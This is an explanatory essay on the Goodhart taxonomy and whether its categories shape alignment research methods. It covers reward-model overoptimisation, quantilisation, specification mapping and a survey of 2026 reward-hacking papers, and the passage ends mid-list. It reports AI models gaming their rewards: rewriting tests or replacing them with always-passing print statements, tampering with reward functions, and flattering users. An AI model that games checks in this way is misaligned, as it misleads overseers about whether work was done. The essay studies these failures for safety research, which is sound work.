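# Do Goodhart categories guide alignment research or only describe it?

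## What are the four Goodhart categories, and what would it mean to use them?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody optimises it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. For example, if a health ministry ranks hospitals by how briefly their patients stay, some hospitals will send patients home too early.

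The ministry's true goal is healthy patients. A true goal is what the designer of a system wants, and usually nobody can measure it directly, so the designer optimises a measurable stand-in called a proxy. Here the proxy is length of stay. The harder the designer optimises the proxy, the more the gap between it and the true goal matters, and AI training is optimisation on a very large scale.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant (2017) argued that Goodhart's law lumps together at least four different mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A few months later, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave the categories simple formal models and split three of them further. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have cited the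 taxonomy ever since. It is much less clear whether any of them use it to choose their methods.

### Training against a proxy

Developers of language models can't write down a formula for a helpful answer, so they learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this score at best a proxy for what users want. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count these checks as proxies too, because they reward a correct final answer however the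 model arrived at it.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The developer leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried this with a small reward model as the proxy and a far larger one standing in for human judgement. One question was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, "A sponge", scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the larger model. The best of 100, something about a tornado, scored 0.90 and −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic (the best of 30,000, about a pothole, did well on both), but averaged over many questions, the larger model's score rose and then fell as n increased. Researchers use the term "overoptimisation" for pushing a proxy past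 the point where the true goal stops improving.

The usual precaution in RLHF is a KL penalty. Training maximises the reward minus a constant times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probability distribution has moved from the starting model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the hope is to stay near the starting model, where the reward model's errors should be small enough for it to still guide training in the right direction. When the precaution fails, the result is often reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. It may pad its answers, flatter the user, or rewrite the tests its code was supposed to pass.

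### The four categories

Write G for the true goal and M for the proxy, as Manheim and Garrabrant do.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four categories and the hardest to avoid. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the luck that raised it. In the model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so a very high M usually reflects both a high G and high noise. Garrabrant illustrates all four categories with basketball, and here the proxy is height. Height helps a player, but he says the best player was only 6 feet 3, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

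In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary ones. The example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 8 feet 11 because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. Under model insufficiency, the designer has learned an approximation that works well enough over the observed range but badly outside it, such as a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. Under regime change, the relationship between proxy and goal changes past some threshold a, so that G = M + x up to a and G = M + y beyond it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. A commenter on the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* offered an example closer to AI, in which a smile on a human-looking face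 ordinarily indicates a happy human, but not in a world with many more lifelike dummies than people.

Both of these failures can happen to somebody who only picks among existing options. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that raises the proxy without raising the goal, because the two are not causally linked in the right way. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and takes up basketball. Height is now the goal and skill is the proxy. Practice improves the person's skill but does not make them taller. Garrabrant's test for this category is whether the failure disappears when you sample instead of intervening. It does here, because if you pick a skilled player out of a crowd, you will probably get a tall person.

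Manheim and Garrabrant list three such interventions. The designer may act on a shared cause of the goal and the proxy, like a teacher who drills general exam technique and so weakens the correlation between scores on two tests. The designer may hold constant a variable on the causal chain between goal and proxy, so that the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Or the designer may set the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

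In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goal exploits the proxy. For example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height. One branch, adversarial misalignment, covers agents who know which measure the designer will select on and prepare for it. In the model, the designer selects on M = G + X, where G is the designer's goal and X is noise that averages zero. The agent sees that choice and adopts its own metric, which is its private goal multiplied by X. Across all cases, that metric is uncorrelated with the agent's goal because X is negative as often as it is positive. But the designer keeps the cases with high M, which tend to have high X, and this selection makes the agent's metric rise with the agent's goal.

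The other branch consists of cobra effects, named after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In these cases, the designer causes the failure by rewarding the agent for raising the proxy. In the normal cobra effect, the agent then changes the causal structure, as the breeders did. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects more strongly for the proxy, which makes regressional or extremal failures worse.

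An adversary always works through one of the other mechanisms, so the label "adversarial" describes who is responsible more than what happens statistically. Critics noticed this early, for example in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*. Some recent work, such as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), defines the labels more loosely than the original definitions did.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer draws answers from a language model and scores them with a reward model. The score is a proxy, M = G + X, where G is the answer's true quality and X is noise. G and X are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If an answer scores 4, how good is it?

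Gao and colleagues give a general formula for this case. With both means at zero it reduces to:

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

"Var" is the variance, a measure of spread. Here the predicted quality is 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2. Quality and noise vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the score. A better reward model would shrink the prediction less. With a noise variance of one third, a score of 4 would predict a quality of 3.

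The developer may be disappointed by the answer's quality but has no reason to pick a different one. A score of 3 predicts a quality of 1.5, and a score of 5 would predict 2.5. Expected quality rises by half a point for every point of proxy score, without limit, so no rule based on the score alone does better on average than picking the highest-scoring answer. True quality still varies around its predicted value, with a variance of one half, and an answer that scores 3 will turn out better than one that scores 4 about three times in ten.

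Now suppose that answers scoring above 3 are of a different kind, such as very long ones that the reward model scores highly but readers abandon, and that each is worth 3 points less than before. This is a regime change with its threshold at 3. A score of 4 now predicts 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than an answer picked at random, while a score of 3 still predicts 1.5. The best choice is now the answer with the highest score that is not above 3. (Only a score above 9 would make up for the loss, and about one answer in ten billion scores that high.) The developer could easily miss this in advance, because only about one answer in 59 scores above 3, and a check of the reward model against human judgement on a few dozen ordinary answers may well include none of them.

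Best-of-n sampling brings the difference out. The table gives averages for the winning answer as the developer draws more of them.

| Answers drawn | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality, noise only | Winner's true quality, with the break at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.71 |

More draws always help when there is only noise, but with the break, ten draws help and a hundred do harm. The proxy score rises identically in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the harm.

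The steady improvement in the noise-only column depends on the noise being normal, or at least not heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous values are rare but far more common than in a normal one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that if the error has much heavier tails than the goal, true quality rises under light selection and then falls back to the average, because almost all the top scorers are there due to very large errors. The essay still classes this as regressional, since the error remains independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, even under a KL penalty, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the starting model and doing no more good than it. The open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring, although they doubted that real errors are independent of quality.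 *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews related results in which the tail of the error determines whether further optimisation is useful, useless or harmful.

The label "regressional" therefore does not imply that it is safe to keep optimising. But independent noise, however heavy its tails, cannot make the selected answers worse on average than random ones, so the −0.71 in the table does point to some other mechanism, though a fall that stayed above the random average would not.

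### Describing and prescribing

A taxonomy has descriptive value if it helps people explain what went wrong and distinguish failures that look alike. It has prescriptive value if knowing the category changes what somebody does next. Of the two founding texts, Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is the more descriptive. They concentrate on models and close by hoping that their categories will help explain situations in policy, machine learning and alignment. Garrabrant's original post also gives advice for every category, such as finding a more tightly correlated proxy for regressional failures and stopping short of extreme proxy values for extremal ones.

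The four grades below are a scale for telling the two kinds of value apart in published research. They rank a piece of work by how much of it would change if the category were removed. The scale was made for this question and isn't established in the literature, and another reader might draw the lines elsewhere. The examples all concern an imaginary team that trains a language model to summarise the news.

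The lowest grade of use is a passing citation. The team cites Manheim and Garrabrant in its introduction to support the claim that optimising an imperfect reward can do harm, but the paper doesn't mention any of the four categories. The team could have cited any other source on Goodhart's law instead.

Suppose instead that the team adds a KL penalty because nearly everyone does, and the summaries improve. In the discussion section, the team explains that training without the penalty had suffered from extremal Goodhart. This is interpretive use, in which a category explains a result or method the team already has. The explanation may be right, and it may help readers connect this failure to others, but removing it would not change the method or the results.

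Inferential use is more demanding because the category has to support a prediction, a limit or a conclusion that the team would not have drawn without it. Suppose the team notices that accurate summaries tend to name their sources, and suspects that the link is not causal. If the suspicion is right, selecting the existing summaries that name the most sources should still yield accurate ones, but instructing the model to name more sources should not make its summaries more accurate. The idea of causal Goodhart leads the team to test both predictions together. Both hold, so the team concludes that a count of named sources would make a bad training target.

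Selective use requires the team to identify the category first and give it as the reason for choosing one method over another. Suppose the budget covers either more human ratings, which would make the reward model less noisy, or a cap on how far training may push the score. Before spending anything, the team runs best-of-n sampling with n going up to 1,000 and asks people to judge the winners. It commits in writing to treat the problem as regressional and buy the ratings if quality keeps rising with n, or to treat it as extremal and build the cap if the winners end up worse than randomly chosen summaries. The winners end up worse, so the team builds the cap and gives the diagnosis as the reason in its paper.

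Selective use is the demanding test partly because the label has to come before the result. A label chosen afterward can be made to fit whichever method worked. The failure could have been called extremal if the cap had helped, or regressional if the extra ratings had, and either write-up would read as though the label had guided the choice of method. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the categories often occur together, so some plausible label is nearly always available.

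Using a category requires the right timing, and also that a different category would have led to a different method. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty. A team that would have included one under any diagnosis has not chosen it by category, even if it named the category correctly on the first day. The imaginary team qualifies because it would have spent the money on the raters if quality had kept rising.

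This standard applies only to what researchers write down. Papers describe the chosen method at length and the rejected ones briefly or not at all. A researcher may think "this is just noise, get more labels" at a whiteboard and never record it. Finding no selective use in the literature would therefore show only that researchers don't report choosing methods this way, not that they never do it. The literature could also overstate selective use, since researchers can present a lucky guess as a diagnosis after the fact. A higher grade also doesn't mean better research, because a sound inference that changes nobody's method may be more valuable than a method chosen carefully on the basis of a wrong diagnosis.

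## Which remedies did the taxonomy's authors attach to each category?

At the start of *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant says he will explain how to mitigate each of the four effects, and he ends his account of each one with a section headed "Mitigation". In principle, a designer could identify a failure's category and look up the remedy. That would work only if the remedies differ between categories and are specific enough to follow.

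### Garrabrant's advice

For regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant mainly advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy score. A designer who can choose between proxies should use the one that correlates more closely with the goal. That advice is sound, but a designer hardly needs to diagnose regressional Goodhart to follow it.

He is more specific about how to estimate the winner's true value. A designer who knows the exact relationship between proxy and goal can calculate it, as in the reward-model example, where a score of 4 predicted a quality of 2. A designer can also find a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's, then choose with the first and estimate with the second. If a second reward model with its own noise rescored the answers that got a 4 from the first, its scores would average 2, the correct estimate. Machine learning researchers do the same when they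 set aside part of their data for testing. Neither method changes which answer the designer should pick.

Picking the top score is also riskier than Garrabrant suggests when the error is heavy-tailed, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Calculating the expected value is no complete answer either. Abram Demski had once written that Bayesian reasoning, which discounts a score for the noise it probably contains, beats regressional Goodhart. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

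For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it lands in a domain drastically unlike the one where the designer learned the proxy. He names two methods, quantilisation and regularisation. Regularisation means penalising solutions for being too complicated or too far from some starting point, and the KL penalty is one form of it. A designer could implement either method, but it is hard to know how high a proxy value is too high. In the reward-model example, a developer who had correctly diagnosed extremal Goodhart would still have had to find the break at 3.

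For causal Goodhart, Garrabrant first suggests choosing between existing options instead of intervening. His example is choosing an algorithm by its results on test inputs. The choice has no effect on how well the algorithm performs, so causal Goodhart can't arise. He admits that designers can't always do this. When they have to intervene, they can try to infer the causal structure by statistical methods and check that the proxy causes the goal. This advice is much vaguer, since inferring causal structure is a research field of its own.

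In 2017, Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example of this category, and he thought most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem. Coding models that rewrite their own tests are now an example. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi still treat causality as a central question in formalising Goodhart's law in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, argues that a correlation between proxy and target doesn't show whether the target will keep improving as optimisation pressure grows.

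Garrabrant has the least to offer on adversarial Goodhart, and says so. Against adversaries who are not superintelligent, he suggests keeping the proxy secret, for example by not telling employees which metrics are used to evaluate them. Manheim later discussed secrecy in a guide to designing metrics. Garrabrant doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligence. His other idea is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have almost no control over the result. For example, a complicated search for a plan to get to Mars might return one that involves building a superintelligence, which gets you to Mars and then kills you. If you ask only for the fastest route, a plan with that extra step may lose to one without it. Garrabrant stresses that this "is not a good plan" and that "it is just all I have".

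The remedies differ, and some conflict. A designer facing only regressional Goodhart should take the highest score, while one facing extremal Goodhart should avoid it. The simple-proxy idea requires the hardest optimisation of all, and Garrabrant notes that "Extremal Goodhart will still kill you", because the fastest route to Mars will probably involve acceleration that humans can't survive. A correct diagnosis would therefore be useful, but his regressional advice explicitly assumes that no other effect is present, and he gives no procedure for a designer who suspects two at once.

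### How quantilisation works

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant also worked. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised the proposal. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The system ranks those actions by expected utility, which serves as the proxy. It then keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. If q is 100%, the system imitates the human. As q shrinks towards zero, the system becomes an ordinary maximiser.

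When q = 1%, the system discards 99% of the probability, so the remaining actions become 100 times as likely as before, which is the most any action can gain. If the trusted distribution gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million and the proxy ranks it first, a maximiser would take that action every time, while the quantiliser would take it once in 10,000 choices.

The same arithmetic applies to any harm that can be measured as a number of zero or more. The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of sampling from the trusted distribution, or 100 times when q = 1%. This guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Taylor also showed that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

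MIRI's example is a system for curing cancer that could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. Humans would very rarely do that, so the trusted distribution gives it little weight. Quantilising also has an advantage over telling a system to settle for a good-enough result, because such a system might build a maximiser to get that result. A quantiliser will avoid building one if that action is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

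The guarantee only limits expected harm relative to the baseline, and the result depends heavily on q. In the reward-model example with the break at 3, a quantiliser with q = 10% would produce answers with an average true quality of about 0.73, well above the −0.05 of a random answer. With q = 1%, the average would fall to about −1.12, because every answer in the top 1% scores above 3. Only about one random answer in 59 scores that high, so the expected harm from the break is 59 times the baseline, within the permitted 100 times. A developer could therefore diagnose extremal Goodhart correctly, choose a remedy that Garrabrant recommends for it, and still do much worse than picking answers at random.

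Taylor identified other limits. The method depends heavily on the trusted distribution, and it performs poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, or when choices are repeated. If a system quantilises two choices separately at q = 1%, a particular pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

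### Did the category produce the remedy?

The dates rule this out for quantilisation. Taylor first posted about quantilisers in September 2015, more than two years before Garrabrant published the taxonomy on December 30, 2017. She had also described the problem in similar terms in *Another view of quantilizers*, from January 2016, where she wrote that a metric which correlates with an objective will often stop doing so at extreme values. In her example, higher output usually makes a paperclip factory more useful to its owner, but a factory that produces an extremely high number of paperclips is probably quite bad for the owner.

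That is extremal Goodhart without the name, and Taylor derived the remedy from it. She assumed that the proxy doesn't overestimate the true objective by much on average across the trusted distribution, and that the errors are otherwise as bad as possible. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to quantilise, or to do nothing if quantilising can't guarantee a benefit.

Regularisation and held-out test data are much older than the taxonomy. Garrabrant matched existing remedies to kinds of failure, which could still help someone who knows the failure but not the remedy. Others soon adopted these matches. In April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presented quantilisation as a way to deal with extremal Goodhart. The paper extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for it. On the scale used here, the label is interpretive, since it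 describes a method that Taylor had already invented.

Some evidence also suggests that the label did not help much. In February 2019, Ryan Carey wrote in *When to use quantilization* that he considered quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety, but that the field had paid it little attention. He thought one reason was that researchers weren't clear what formal problem it solves that other algorithms don't, although Garrabrant had listed it under extremal Goodhart more than a year earlier. Carey then defined the problem himself, in terms of an explicit reward and a family of possible implicit ones. This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that the extremal Goodhart label was not precise enough for researchers who might have used the method.

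### The 2018 paper drops the advice

Manheim and Garrabrant left the mitigation parts out of their paper. For each category they give a definition, a simple model and usually an example. They say regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", but don't repeat that the highest-scoring option is still the one to choose. In their conclusion they hope that the dynamics will be "useful to explain" situations. The paper goes into more detail on the mechanisms, as Garrabrant said when he introduced it in MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

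Anyone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills should account for the windmills' own effect on the wind. More generally, when the designer's action changes the causal structure, a moderate intervention can work better than an extreme one.

Unfortunately, the paper gives no advice for its new subdivisions, which could have supported better advice than the original four categories. A more flexible model, or data from a wider range, might fix model insufficiency. Under regime change, more data from the same range would be useless, and the designer would have to look beyond the threshold or stay below it. Garrabrant's single piece of advice for extremal Goodhart does not distinguish between these cases.

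### Manheim's six conclusions

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, which he posted in March 2018, Manheim draws six conclusions about the three non-adversarial categories. He leaves adversarial Goodhart for later, although he considers it arguably more important. He calls the first four conclusions restatements of well-understood claims in AI safety and thinks researchers appreciate the last two less well.

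The first two conclusions deal with regressional and extremal Goodhart together. Designers should not allow unconstrained optimisation of a fixed metric, but should limit how hard the system optimises, let people keep correcting the metric through oversight, or both (conclusion 1). A system exploring its options should not move too quickly before somebody checks the results externally, especially in situations its data does not cover (conclusion 2). Manheim expects strategies for regressional effects to be closely related to those for extremal effects, or useful in the same cases.

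Garrabrant, by contrast, had told designers facing only regressional Goodhart to take the highest score. Garrabrant is right if the noise is normally distributed. Manheim's caution suits a designer who can't rule out long tails or a change of regime, and few designers can. But that designer would take the same precautions in either category, so the distinction between the two would no longer affect the choice of method.

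The other four conclusions concern causal Goodhart, which Manheim thinks is harder to avoid by being careful. Getting causality right takes a lot of computation and data, and building AI won't change that (conclusion 3). He disputes Garrabrant's suggestion that designers can infer the causal structure statistically. He argues that even randomised controlled trials don't reveal it well unless researchers test every combination of factors. Small causal mistakes can also have terrible effects, which may become obvious only after a long delay (conclusion 4). He alludes to China's campaign to protect crops by killing birds, which had also been eating other pests.

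In Conclusion 5, Manheim predicts that causal mistakes will appear once early AI systems are fully deployed, rather than in limited tests beforehand. Test environments are usually simple and well specified, and people normally choose a system's available actions using their own causal understanding, which hides the problem. Conclusion 6 is that impact minimisation, which penalises a system for changing the world too much, is unlikely to fix causal mistakes. The system would estimate its impact with the same faulty causal model that produced its plan, so it would overlook the same side effects. He thinks the only approach that avoids the problem is an oracle, an AI that answers questions but does not act.

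These two conclusions come closer to inferential use than anything in the 2018 paper, because the difference between selecting and intervening supports a prediction and a limit on a known method. Manheim argues for them without experiments, describes the post as provisional, and says he isn't very familiar with the various strands of AI safety research.

Readers challenged Manheim on that. One thought existing research programmes already covered the problem implicitly, since a well-designed AI would understand the risk of causal Goodhart and act conservatively when it was high. Manheim doubted this but had not followed the programmes closely. When asked in what sense discovering causal structure is NP-hard (roughly, infeasible to compute in large cases), he pointed to a paper and said computational complexity was not his area.

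Later, another reader was still unsure what counted as causal Goodhart. Manheim replied with a story about a person who asks an AI for a glass of water. The AI knows that water can be ordinary or heavy, and serves equal amounts of each. The person doesn't know that heavy water exists, and the harm takes months to appear, so human feedback might not catch the mistake. The story illustrates the danger well, but a designer would struggle to derive a diagnostic test from it.

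A different commenter proposed three remedies that were more concrete than those in the post:

- an impact measure that counts changes to the causal structure itself, and that might work even if the system's picture of that structure is wrong
- giving the AI a human model of the causal structure along with the metric, so that it can tell when a plan violates the designer's assumptions
- having the AI explain how its plan would raise the proxy

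To illustrate the last idea, the commenter imagined an AI meant to make people happy and scored by an online questionnaire. If its plan is to hack the questionnaire, a person can see the problem without understanding the hack. Manheim found the ideas interesting, but he wasn't sure how the first would work with arbitrarily complex structures. He objected that the other two require people to understand the domain, which they often don't.

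### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

In 2019 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, both then at DeepMind, tried to connect categories with solutions more systematically. Krakovna posted their work on LessWrong, under the name Vika, as *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They started from another taxonomy, which divides safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining a system's purpose, and that taxonomy distinguishes three versions of the objective. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer states, and the revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

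Krakovna and Kumar added two more specifications. The model specification is the best proxy available within the chosen formalism, such as the best possible reward function over a given set of states. The implementation specification is the code that runs. The full order is ideal, model, design, implementation and revealed, and they assigned a kind of failure to each gap between consecutive specifications.

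| Gap | What goes wrong | Category | Solutions they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't fully express what the designer wants | Regressional | None |
| Model to design | The stated reward invites specification gaming or side effects | Extremal | Quantilisation, inverse reward design, impact measures |
| Design to implementation | The agent tampers with its reward, feedback or off switch | Causal | Approval-direction, counterfactual variables |
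| Implementation to revealed | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | No single category | None |

The extremal row uses both subtypes from the 2018 paper. In one well-known case of specification gaming, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the same reward blocks instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and Kumar class this as regime change, because the agent took the reward function outside the domain its designer had in mind. If a robot breaks a vase because its reward function doesn't include vases, the damage is a side effect, which they class as model insufficiency.

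For both subtypes, they recommend taking the proxy less literally. Quantilisation does this by adding uncertainty. Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in familiar situations and avoids extrapolating from it. Impact measures add a term for preferences the designer left out.

Their example of causal Goodhart comes from a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds, where the agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area. The agent can change its reward function to reward rocks as well, and so increase its reward without delivering another diamond. The solutions to this problem change the causal graph so that the agent no longer benefits from tampering. In approval-direction, for example, the agent chooses actions that an overseer would approve of.

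Krakovna and Kumar hoped that a consistent classification would help researchers develop solutions for entire classes of problems, including problems nobody had yet identified. This aim is more prescriptive than the 2018 paper's. If a new failure were a form of tampering, researchers would know to look for a way to remove the incentive to tamper. However, the solutions in the table were all existing proposals, and Krakovna and Kumar don't describe a case where the mapping led anyone to a new one.

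They are also unsure about two parts of the mapping. The first is whether the model specification divides regressional from extremal Goodhart, since a badly chosen formalism can systematically miss the ideal in ways that produce extremal effects. They list solutions on only one side of that division, so a researcher who misclassified a problem could find none. The second is where adversarial Goodhart belongs, since it could occur anywhere between the ideal and the implementation.

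Another difficulty is that the mapping and Manheim's post use "causal Goodhart" for failures that need different remedies. For Manheim, it is a mistake about how the world works, and a better causal model would help prevent it. In Rocks & Diamonds, the agent needn't be mistaken about anything. It has found a way to raise its reward, and a better causal model might help it find more ways. A researcher who knew only that a problem was "causal" could therefore choose the wrong remedy.

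The post received few comments. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, welcomed it as a way to connect people's work across the field. He also suggested a link to another pair of categories, though Krakovna disagreed with part of his suggestion. Nobody in the thread reported using the mapping to choose a solution. About a year later, Krakovna reviewed the post and said that writing it had clarified her thinking and that she still endorsed the mapping. But she had hoped that others would propose other mappings, and the low engagement made her think such exercises were less valuable than she had thought.

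## How often do the category labels appear in papers that propose methods?

Krakovna's disappointment was about one forum post. Counting how often the four categories appear in papers that propose methods against reward hacking would measure uptake more broadly, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Three searches for a citation analysis of Manheim and Garrabrant's paper found none. Three more searches, for a survey of how alignment researchers choose their methods, found only work on related questions.

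The closest survey, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), asks researchers how often they run lab studies, field studies, interviews and other research on people, and how much they would like to. The answers can show which of these methods are popular, but not what diagnosis led researchers to use them.

Two other projects study papers instead of people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from four seed papers with more than 1,000 citations each and scored 94 influential alignment papers by hand for their philosophical positions on value. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes drawing a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas, including RLHF, and coding each paper twice for five yes-or-no markers of research practice. In a pilot, every paper coded lacked independent verification. Either design would suit a study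 of the Goodhart categories, but neither project looks for them.

### A count of five papers

The count below is a small substitute made for this question. It uses a search of the preprint server arXiv for "mitigating reward hacking", covering papers since January 2025. The query contains no category label, so it should not favour papers that use one. The search returned six papers. The sample excludes one, a survey of existing work, and includes the other five, all from 2026.

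Four of the five papers propose a new method. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what a model has learned to optimise and removes the parts that encourage hacking. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits reward models so that they no longer reward particular tricks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) penalises shortcuts during training, while *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) suppresses hacking as the trained model runs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a small coding game in which hacking is easy to measure, and uses it to compare several remedies.

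| Paper | Parts covered | Cites the taxonomy? | Names a category? | Grade of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Whole paper | No | No | None |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Whole paper | No | No | None |
| Meek and colleagues | Main text, references A to S | No | No | None |
| Wu and Tang | First half, without references | Not checked | Not in that half | Open |
| Liu and colleagues | First third, without references | Not checked | Not in that third | Open |

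None of the three settled papers uses the taxonomy or even cites it in passing. The two open papers might still cite it.

At least some of these researchers know the literature on Goodhart's law. Khalifa and colleagues quote Strathern's wording in their introduction and later call reward hacking a "structural consequence of Goodhart's Law", citing two newer works, including *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues. Meek and colleagues cite the same paper for a result about when proxies can be hacked. Researchers who only need to cite a source on the law have plenty to choose from, and the 2018 taxonomy is no longer the obvious choice.

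### What the researchers sorted by instead

The five teams did not do without categories. They used other ones, and some of those affected the method.

In the clearest case, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one hacked, and sorted them into 13 patterns in five groups: fake authority, broken reasoning, telling users what they want to hear, answering a different question, and polished writing that hides mistakes. For professional topics, such as law and compliance, a language model rewrote each good answer into a hacked one of about the same length, so that a reward model could not use length to separate them. Eight reward models then scored the pairs, and each had its own weak points. One preferred the good answer every time for one kind of broken reasoning, but only 21% of the time when the hacked answer had merely dropped the caveats.

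The repair depends on this diagnosis. For each reward model, the team picks the three or four professional patterns that it handles worst on the training examples. For each pattern, they take the pairs that the model ranked wrongly and average the difference between its internal representations of the hacked answer and the good one, which gives a direction that represents the trick. They then remove those directions from the model's last step, which turns the representation into a score. On the targeted patterns, the edited models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often than the originals and 13.7 points more often than models fine-tuned on similar examples.

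A different list of patterns would produce a different edit. This is close to selective use, except that the pattern determines where to aim the method, not which method to use. But the patterns are not Goodhart categories, and a Goodhart diagnosis probably would not have distinguished most of them. Fake authority and missing caveats both look like causal Goodhart, because both raise the score through something the reward model associates with good answers, without making the answer good. The patterns are useful because someone can write matched examples of each and a program can calculate a direction from them, whereas the label "causal" comes with no examples.

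Wu and Tang also used a diagnosis to choose a target. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models first rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones. They then returned to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded because the problems were hard. Finally, they went back to hacking and replaced the tests with print statements that always pass. When Wu and Tang made the problems easier, one model kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking.

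Wu and Tang then looked for the concepts of taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of an evaluation in the models' internal activations. The shortcut concept tracked hacking most closely. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 97 at telling hacked attempts from the rest, against 51 to 57 for irrelevant concepts such as verbosity. The method therefore gives less credit in training to attempts with a high shortcut score. Wu and Tang note that the method would work with any concept that tracks the unwanted behaviour, so they could have penalised deception instead if it had tracked hacking most closely.

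Meek and colleagues came closer to choosing between methods. A common way to steer a model away from a behaviour is to add a fixed vector to its activations at every step. But just before a hack, activity along the "hacking" direction seemed to jump around, and the team suspected that short spikes mattered more than a steady drift. They give this as their reason for trying a cap, which leaves the activations alone until they pass a threshold. This is not a good example of using a Goodhart category to choose a method, because spikes are not a Goodhart category and the team also tried the fixed vector.

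Their results give reason not to trust a diagnosis too much. On programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, the model originally hacked 27% of the time, and capping reduced this to 3% or less. But a vector that the team found by optimisation and added at every step worked best. It cut hacking to 0% and raised the share of ordinary problems the model solved from 75% to 82%. Giving the model written principles against reward hacking reduced hacking to 2%, though the team expects such instructions to become less effective in long tasks.

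Khalifa and colleagues chose by what a developer is able to check. In their game, a model has to reach a target number using arithmetic, and it can edit both the file with the problem and the file that tests the answer. The team first trained models on examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. That was enough for some of them to cheat heavily in later reinforcement learning. They tried four remedies on the worst affected model:

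- instructions not to touch the tests
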